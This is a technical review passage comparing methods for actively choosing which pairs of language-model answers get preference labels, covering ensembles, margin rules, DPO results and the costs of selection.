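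Fine-tuning does not always make a model too uniform. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided how often two of a model's answers match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming tasks, where they measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, the four models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were too varied.

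More human examples moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it, but small training sets could move them further away. One model that started near the human level on a survey rose to 2.22 before falling back towards 1. In a separate test with small models and artificial languages, limited training data left some models too varied and others too uniform. These results concern imitation of human answers. More preference data would not remove the narrowing that comes from maximizing reward.

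These studies measure how much texts differ, not how much a reward model could learn from comparing them. *NoveltyBench* counts two recommendations of the same car as duplicates, but comparing them could teach a reward model something important if one makes a false claim about the car's safety. Conversely, people may like two very different names for a horse equally, in which case the preference label is random.

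### Choosing prompts by preference variance

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measure preference variance, which is closer to the value of a comparison. For each prompt, they sample five answers, score them with an existing reward model and calculate the predicted preference p for every pair. Preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)² over these pairs. It is 0 if every pair is a toss-up and 0.25 if the winner of every pair is certain. In the caution example, it would be about 0.001, 0.07 and 0.23 for the three gaps.

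They argue that low-variance prompts teach DPO little, because

size of the training update ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3),

where C depends on the model and the length of its answers. Cutting the variance to an eighth halves the bound. But this is only an upper limit, so a high-variance prompt need not produce a large update.

Taken literally, the bound also implies that DPO can't update the model at the start of training, yet DPO does learn from its first labels. The bound's variance is calculated from the rewards implied by the model's own changes since training began. These rewards are all zero at the start, so every predicted preference is 50% and the variance is zero. A second theorem uses the external reward model's variance instead, but adds error terms that can easily exceed 0.25. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory.

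Guo and colleagues trained two models on two datasets, using the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. On a standard benchmark that corrects for answer length, models trained on the high-variance half beat those trained on the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The researchers used the same reward model to calculate the variance and to pair each prompt's highest-scoring answer, as the winner, with its lowest-scoring one, so high-variance prompts also tended to supply clearer contrasts.

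In another test, training on the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% on the full dataset. The test did not include a random tenth for comparison, so it does not establish a label ratio of 10. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, although a language model produced them.

Preference variance is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because it favours prompts for which an existing reward model predicts clear winners. Labelling these prompts may add little to that reward model, but it can still help train a language model to write the preferred answers more often.

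### Thirty source models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* widened the candidate pool by having 30 models from 12 families each answer every prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and each received a random instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest. An ensemble of heads estimated the answers' rewards for the active rules, and a large language model, rather than people, judged the answers.

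They compared nine rules for picking one pair per prompt:

| Rule | How it picks the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Average gap in judge's score (1 to 5) | Gain after DPO (points) | Gain of reward model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers and one of the others | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
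| DeltaQwen | Always a large Qwen model over a small one | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Infomax | Pair with the most uncertain preference | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | Safest good answer and its strongest rival | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A likely winner and a likely loser | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
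| DeltaUCB | Pair that could plausibly have the largest gap | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and both gains are relative to the same starting model. DPO generally gains more when the gap in score between the two answers is larger. The three older active rules, from Infomax to MaxMinLCB, produced small gaps and did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling had worked very well for Dwaracherla and colleagues, but they tested whether a reward model could find the best of 100 answers. Here, double Thompson sampling mostly paired two excellent answers, with average scores of 4.86 and 4.58, which gave DPO little to learn from.

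Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two contrast-seeking active rules produced better models than training on 60,000 random pairs. That puts the label ratio above 6, one of the largest gains on text. But the gain depends heavily on the training method. With SimPO, a variant of DPO, random selection gained 16.6 points and double reverse Thompson sampling gained 18.1. With IPO, another variant, they gained 12.3 and 15.8.

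Uncertainty estimates explain little of the DPO result. DeltaQwen did best, yet it used no labels or reward estimates and just assumed that the large model's answer was better. MaxMin also did well without an uncertainty estimate, although it needed the judge to score all 30 answers. The active rules come close to these results with only two judged answers per prompt and, unlike DeltaQwen, also produce good data for reward models.

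Even so, the advantage for reward models is fragile. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DeltaUCB gained an average of 28.2 points, barely more than the 27.8 that random selection gained in the main experiment. They had tuned the selection settings separately for DPO and for reward models, and the repeats may have used the DPO settings. On another set of prompts, double reverse Thompson sampling gained 34.8 points, less than the 36.0 for random selection.

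The most direct evidence about the pool comes from a test that kept double reverse Thompson sampling but changed which models wrote the answers:

| Models in the pool | Gain after DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |

Using the same rule to choose from only the 15 largest models gave worse results than picking at random from all 30, which had gained 4.6 points in the main comparison. The answers in the stronger pool thus offered little useful contrast. The test had no random baseline within each pool, so it shows how much the pool matters but not how the label ratio changes with the pool.

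### Too uniform or too rich

Researchers give opposite reasons for expecting active selection to help little. Guo and colleagues argue that similar answers provide a weak training signal. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that a model's own answers are so informative during training that choosing among them at random is enough.

In the caution example, all the pairs provide almost no information when the reward gap is 0.3, and almost all of them provide nearly all the information there is to learn when it is 30. In both cases, the best pair provides only slightly more bits per label than an average pair. Choosing pairs helps most at gaps in between, where some pairs are informative and many are not.

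A tie between active and random selection doesn't show whether the candidate pool is too uniform or already varied enough. The learning curve for random selection can help distinguish the two, because labeling randomly selected examples improves the model slowly when the pool is too uniform and quickly when it is varied. Adding more contrasting answers should help in the first case but make little difference in the second.

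### Widening the pool, and what it costs

Using several source models worked in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but it shifts some of the work from labelling to generation. The models wrote thirty answers to each of about 61,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total. This took an estimated 600 GPU-hours, and the learner selected only two answers per prompt for comparison. Generation may still cost little compared with human labelling. The ten-model pool kept most of the benefit with a third of the answers.

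Another drawback is that the text becomes less like what the trained model will write. When a very large model is compared with a very small one, the losing completion may have faults that the trained model never produces. The reward model might also learn to recognise the writing style of particular models instead of quality. DeltaQwen's poor result for reward models is consistent with this concern, and the researchers attribute it to the narrow range of text those two models produce.

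Raising the sampling temperature needs only one model. Sampling at temperature T takes each possible next word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more common. Suppose one sensible word has a 90% chance, nine other sensible words have 1.1% each, and 10,000 nonsensical words share the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the nine alternatives together rise from 10% to 28%, but nonsense rises from 0.1% to 14%. Over ten such words, the chance of avoiding nonsense falls from 99% to 23%.

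Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this pattern across 14 models. Cutting off the least likely words does not solve the problem, because sensible and nonsensical words are mixed together in the ranking, and a cutoff strict enough to keep out errors also removes many good alternatives. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw quality fall sharply when they raised the temperature to get more varied characters.

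Deliberately pairing answers of very different quality can also produce uninformative comparisons. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which pairs answers from stronger and weaker models, notes that small models sometimes repeated words until they reached the length limit. Comparing a normal answer with one of those teaches that endless repetition is bad, which a capable model hardly needs to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that obviously bad rejected answers may teach format or refusal but not subtle truthfulness, while very similar answers make labels noisy and expensive.

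*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether to maximize the difference in quality or keep it small. It proposes drawing rejected answers from those that the current model writes more often than the ideal model would. This targets the current model's faults, but it depends on the ideal model, which training is supposed to find.

In the caution example, the best pair of answers to compare changes during learning. The most and least cautious answers are the best pair while it is unclear whether people want more caution or less. Once it is clear that they want more, the remaining uncertainty may be about how much is too much, and comparing two fairly cautious answers would be more useful.

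An easier way to get varied answers is to ask the model for a different one while keeping its earlier answers in the context. When Zhang and colleagues tried this for *NoveltyBench*, three large models became about as varied as human writers, whereas rephrasing the prompt or asking for originality helped only slightly. The answers probably stay closer to the model's normal writing than high-temperature text does. Zhang and colleagues measured the answers' variety and quality, but they did not test whether comparing them produces a better reward model.

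## Selecting comparisons while the language model trains, 2024 to 2026

In online training, the pool of candidates changes as the language model learns. The model writes new answers, a person or a judge model compares some of them, and the model trains on the results before it writes the next batch. The random baseline therefore draws its pairs from the model's latest answers.

Two results from 2026 seem to disagree about whether active selection beats this baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent advantage. An experiment with Google's Gemma 9B used online training and a tenth of the labels to match offline training, which collects all its comparisons before the language model starts to learn. The tenfold saving therefore combines the benefit of fresh answers with the benefit of choosing among them.

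### Choosing the pair with the largest margin

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a rule from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, who designed it for direct preference optimization (DPO). Since DPO fits the language model itself to the comparisons, the model doubles as its own reward model, in which the reward of answer y to prompt x is

β · log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)),

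where p is the current model's probability, p₀ is the starting model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model.

In each round, Muldrew and colleagues' program drew 2,048 Reddit posts to summarize or 4,000 film-review openings to continue in a positive tone. The current model, with about 800 million parameters, wrote two completions for each. The program sent the 128 highest-ranking pairs to GPT-4 for labelling, then retrained the model from its starting weights on all the labels so far.

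Two ranking rules were tested, separately and together. The first favours prompts with high entropy, meaning the model spreads its probability over many different answers. The second favours pairs with the largest margin, which is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers. Like preference variance, the margin rule favours clear predicted winners, which is nearly the reverse of uncertainty sampling.

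Muldrew and colleagues justify this by arguing that the model learns most from its confident mistakes, because DPO gives them the most weight. If the model gives the preferred answer an implicit reward m points above the rejected one, the example has a weight of 1/(1 + exp(m)). A confident mistake (m = −2) gets a weight of 0.88, an undecided pair (m = 0) gets 0.5, and a confident success (m = 2) gets 0.12.

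But the program has to choose pairs before it knows which predictions are mistakes. On average, a pair with a large margin gets more weight than an undecided one only if the model is wrong about such pairs more than half the time. If the model is calibrated, it is wrong about 12% of pairs with a margin of 2, and their average weight is only 0.21. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the pairs the rule selected, but the weights alone don't explain why the rule would help. The contrast between answers may be a better explanation. A large margin probably means the two answers are very different, and DPO also learned most from contrasting pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

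The results, averaged over nine runs, show a modest gain. For film reviews, the table gives the win rate against the starting model, and for Reddit posts the win rate against human-written summaries:

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
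| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting by entropy alone did about as well as random selection on film reviews and slightly better on Reddit. No rule had a clear lead after the first 128 labels. Before training, the current and starting models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the margin rule cannot rank the comparisons.

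Based on straight-line interpolation between the film-review results, random selection would need about 450 labels to match 256 chosen by margin, and about 700 to match 512, or roughly 1.8 and 1.4 times as many. The labels were more consistent than most human ones. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 twice about the same 50 pairs, it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

### The same rule on newer models

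*Random Is Hard to Beat* applies the combined rule, which selects by entropy and then by margin, to four newer models: Gemma 2B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained them for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each setting. Each run had 625 steps of 64 comparisons and apparently used each comparison four times, so it needed about 10,000 labels.

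The labels came from six judges. Three were reward models, one weak (DeBERTa), one strong (Skywork) and one specialized in safety (Beaver). The other three were GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The judge that labelled the training pairs also measured the trained model's win rate against its starting point.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of setting, judge and model, including all six that used a GPT-5 judge:

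| Setting | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instruction following | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instruction following | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instruction following | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

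These are averages of three runs, so the small gaps may be chance. The 19-point gap for Qwen3 is much larger than the variation between runs, which suggests that the rule did real harm there. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5 trained on chosen pairs scored slightly below 50%, which means it ended up slightly worse than it started.

Win rates from the weaker judges can be misleading. In one run with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, answers averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 the model left all 16 test prompts unanswered, yet its win rate was above 70%. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the models had kept their general abilities.

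Active selection sometimes appeared to preserve benchmark accuracy better than random selection. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness on randomly selected pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with the DeBERTa judge. With actively selected pairs, it barely fell under either judge. The researchers suggest that active selection may reduce the variation between runs when training is fragile.

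This evidence comes from few runs. An average loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 across three runs could mean that two lost almost nothing and one lost about 30 points. Selection also failed to prevent some collapses elsewhere. Across the 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six cases with random pairs and in three with chosen pairs. In one of those three, Llama 3.2 3B with the DeBERTa judge on instruction following, the model trained on random pairs had improved slightly.

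The rule also doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty about the reward. Its margin comes from a single model, and can be large because the model was trained on many similar comparisons or because it overgeneralized from a few. Its entropy measures how varied the model's writing is. A request to name a horse has high entropy even if the model already predicts exactly which names people like. Entropy also grows with length, because the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If every word is equally uncertain, a 200-word answer has ten times the entropy of a 20-word one, so the rule may select prompts simply because they call for long answers.

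The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Their result is good evidence against using this rule by default with newer models, but it doesn't show how a rule based on epistemic uncertainty would have performed.

### What the tenfold saving consists of

The Gemma 9B experiment did use an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, describes the set-up: about 200,000 training prompts, and simulated human choices from a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data. The researchers compared four algorithms:

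- Offline training collects a fixed set of comparisons, fits a reward model to them and then trains the language model.
- Periodic training repeats this process at intervals, with new answers from the updated language model.
- Online training updates the reward model and the language model after each batch of comparisons between randomly drawn answers.
- Information-directed training also works online, but it samples 16 answers per prompt and chooses which two to compare.

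Information-directed training with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000. This ratio is a product of two others:

offline / information-directed = (offline / online) × (online / information-directed).

Each name stands for the number of labels that algorithm needs to reach the same win rate. Only the last factor is a label ratio in the sense used for the other experiments, because it is the only one where both learners get fresh answers from the current model. If plain online training needed 50,000 labels, the tenfold saving would be a factor of 4 from training online times 2.5 from choosing pairs. If it needed 25,000, the factor from choosing pairs would be only 1.25.

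The researchers present the four algorithms' results as learning curves. According to The Weekly Salt, periodic and plain online training do better than offline training but not as well as the information-directed version, so the last factor is above 1. It should also be well below 10, since the researchers describe all three alternatives as much better than offline training. The curves do not support a more exact division.

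Earlier online methods tended to improve at first and then get worse. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every reinforcement signal. Some of the benefit of training online, and part of the tenfold figure, came from this change, which is unrelated to how the program selects pairs.

Even the plain online and information-directed algorithms differ in more than how they select comparisons. The three simpler algorithms use a reward model with a linear final layer. The information-directed one replaces that layer with a small network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which could improve the reward model regardless of which pairs people compare. A cleaner test would give the plain online algorithm the same network.

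### A hundred heads and 120 pairs

The information-directed algorithm estimates uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, here an ensemble of 100 heads that share one language model. Each head sums the main reward estimate, the output of a small fixed random network and the output of another network that learns from the labels. The fixed random networks make the heads' estimates differ on kinds of answers that the labels have not covered. The extra parts add well under 5% to the model's nine billion parameters.

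The program chooses among the 120 possible pairs of answers using the maximum-variance rule from 2017, which did not beat random selection in Gleave and Irving's experiment. The new version has far more ensemble members and uses the random networks to keep their predictions from becoming too similar. The current model also generates a new pool of answers for every prompt.

The language model trains on the main reward estimate, without the ensemble, so averaging over 100 heads cannot have directly improved the training signal. That was still a possible explanation when Dwaracherla and colleagues found better results with more heads.

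In one of the researchers' examples, a prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance, which the rule avoids, was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label on it would give information about wording at most. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label can correct a wrong answer.

The researchers produced this example with the heads' initial weights, before training on any labels. At that point, how much the heads disagree depends mainly on how differently the language model represents the two answers. The method may therefore partly be filtering out near-duplicate answers, at least at the start. Comparing it with a rule that picks the two most different embeddings would show how much the learned uncertainty adds.

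### The thousandfold extrapolation

The researchers also project that their algorithm with one million labels would match offline training with one billion, a gain of 1,000. This is an extrapolation. Nobody trained on a billion labels, which is 5,000 times the 200,000 in the measured comparison. To get the projection, the researchers fitted each learning curve with

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

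where n is the number of labels and b controls how fast the win rate approaches 100%. If b is larger for one algorithm than for the other, the gap between them widens without limit. The gain in labels grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ belongs to the information-directed algorithm and b₂ to offline training.

For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. If b₁ were only 1.5 times b₂, the gain at one million labels would be about 70. The forecast is therefore sensitive to small errors in the fitted curves. It also assumes that both algorithms keep following the same formula far beyond the data, and that an advantage found with a simulated rater would hold for people. Like the tenfold figure, the predicted gain combines the benefits of training online and choosing pairs.

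### Comparisons with a passive online learner

Other experiments more clearly separate the effect of using fresh answers from the effect of choosing which ones to compare. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) introduces SEA, an algorithm that uses an ensemble to find promising answers by Thompson sampling. The paper compares SEA with offline training and with passive online training, which takes random pairs from the current model.

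Passive online training learned faster than offline training in every setting, so fresh answers helped even without selection. SEA did better still at all model sizes and with all three training objectives. Its advantage was largest with DPO, where it also beat the rule of Muldrew and colleagues. Another active method, XPO, did slightly better than passive online training at 1 billion parameters but worse with larger models, so active methods do not always beat random pairs.

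*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) extends this approach by also choosing which prompts need a label. For each prompt, the current language model writes 20 answers, and each member of an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the members vote for different answers, an oracle provides the label. The oracle is an existing reward model that stands in for people. If the members mostly agree, their average prediction serves as a synthetic label. Only the language model trains on synthetic labels, because training the ensemble on its own predictions could reinforce its mistakes.

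For each batch, the program sorts the prompts by how split the votes are, then divides them into high- and low-disagreement groups at the point where the two groups differ most, taking their sizes into account. For each prompt in the high-disagreement group, it picks the first answer by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the rival the members disagree about most.

The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with its own judge and a correction for answer length. The number of oracle labels is in brackets:

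| Model | Online DPO, random pairs | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

Both active methods ended ahead of random pairs while using fewer labels. An earlier checkpoint of AERO on Llama 3 8B had already reached 40.6% with 6,600 labels, while random pairs reached about the same score with 38,400, nearly six times as many. That result comes from a single run. The random-pair scores can also fluctuate. For example, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 10.2% after 38,400 labels to 8.8% later in training.

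A ratio of 6 also overstates the effect of selection because AERO's language model trains partly on synthetic labels, which the passive learner doesn't get. A passive learner with its own reward model could produce synthetic labels too, and might then need fewer real ones.

A control experiment on Llama 3.2 1B addresses part of this problem. Singhal and colleagues kept AERO's synthetic labels, pair selection and share of prompts sent to the oracle, but picked those prompts at random. AERO had a higher average win rate than the control at every label budget they shared, and a better overall learning curve in all three runs. Since the two versions differ only in which prompts get oracle labels, this is good evidence that ensemble disagreement helps choose those prompts. The experiment does not measure the benefit of active pair selection, because both versions use it.

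The oracle always gives the same label to the same pair, whereas people often contradict themselves. This should make the gains larger than they would be with human labels. It may also explain why turning off AERO's filter made the results only slightly worse. The filter discards pairs for which the ensemble's average prediction is close to 50/50, in order to avoid noisy labels, but the oracle's labels had no such noise.

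### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| Study | How it chooses | Estimate of reward uncertainty | Labels per run | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | High-entropy prompts, largest margin, or both | None | Up to 768 | Random pairs from the current model |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | High-entropy prompts, then largest margin | None | About 10,000 | Random pairs from the current model |
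| Gemma 9B experiment | Most disputed of 120 pairs | 100 heads | Under 20,000 for the tenfold figure | Offline training for the tenfold figure; also periodic and plain online training |
| AERO | Prompts with split votes, then a likely winner and its most disputed rival | Ensemble | 18,300 to 31,500 | Random pairs online; random prompts in the control |

Of the two studies that did not estimate reward uncertainty, one found a small gain and the other found no consistent gain. The two that used an ensemble found larger savings, although each combined selection with something else. This pattern fits the explanation that active selection has often failed on text because the uncertainty estimates were poor. The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, which compared an ensemble method with the rule of Muldrew and colleagues in the same set-up. However,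 the two methods also differ in their selection rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* instead attributes its result to strong pretraining and the richness of the model's own answers. The same rule helped older models such as GPT-2 and failed on newer ones, which supports this explanation. But Muldrew and colleagues, who tested the older models, also used far fewer labels, a different judge and full retraining after every batch. The margin rule's lead on film reviews shrank from six points at 256 labels to two at 768, so it might have vanished by 10,000 labels even with the older models. Gemma 9B and Llama 3 8B are larger than any model in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and they still seem to have gained from selection. Strong pretraining therefore doesn't rule out a gain, though it could make the gain smaller.

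None of these studies varied how much the candidate answers differ, so they provide little evidence about whether similar answers limit the gain. The sentiment example does show that 16 answers from one model can include both near-duplicates and real disagreements.

### What selection costs

Active selection takes extra computing time because the model has to write and score answers that nobody will compare. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one cycle of choosing comparisons and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The researchers consider the extra time hard to justify even if active selection brought a small gain.

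Whether it is worth paying depends on the price of a label. Suppose a label costs c and choosing it costs an extra s. Active selection is then cheaper overall if

label ratio > 1 + s/c.

At a ratio of 1.4, as in the lower of the two estimates for film reviews, selection saves money only if it costs less than 40% of the price of a label. That is easy when people do the labelling. Even if a cycle produced just one label, three extra minutes on a single GPU would probably cost less than the five minutes of human time that Gleave and Irving allow for comparing two summaries. When a small reward model supplies the labels almost for free, the same three minutes could cost far more than the labels saved. If the ratio is 1 or lower, as it seems to have been with the GPT-5 judges, selection saves no money, whatever the price of labels.

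With an ensemble of small heads, scoring answers adds little computation, and most of the increase comes from generating them. Information-directed training generates 16 answers per label, while random selection needs two. For 20,000 labels, that is 320,000 answers, fewer than the 400,000 that offline training needs for 200,000 labels. Compared with plain online training, selection would reduce the number of answers generated only if it cut the number of labels needed by more than a factor of eight.
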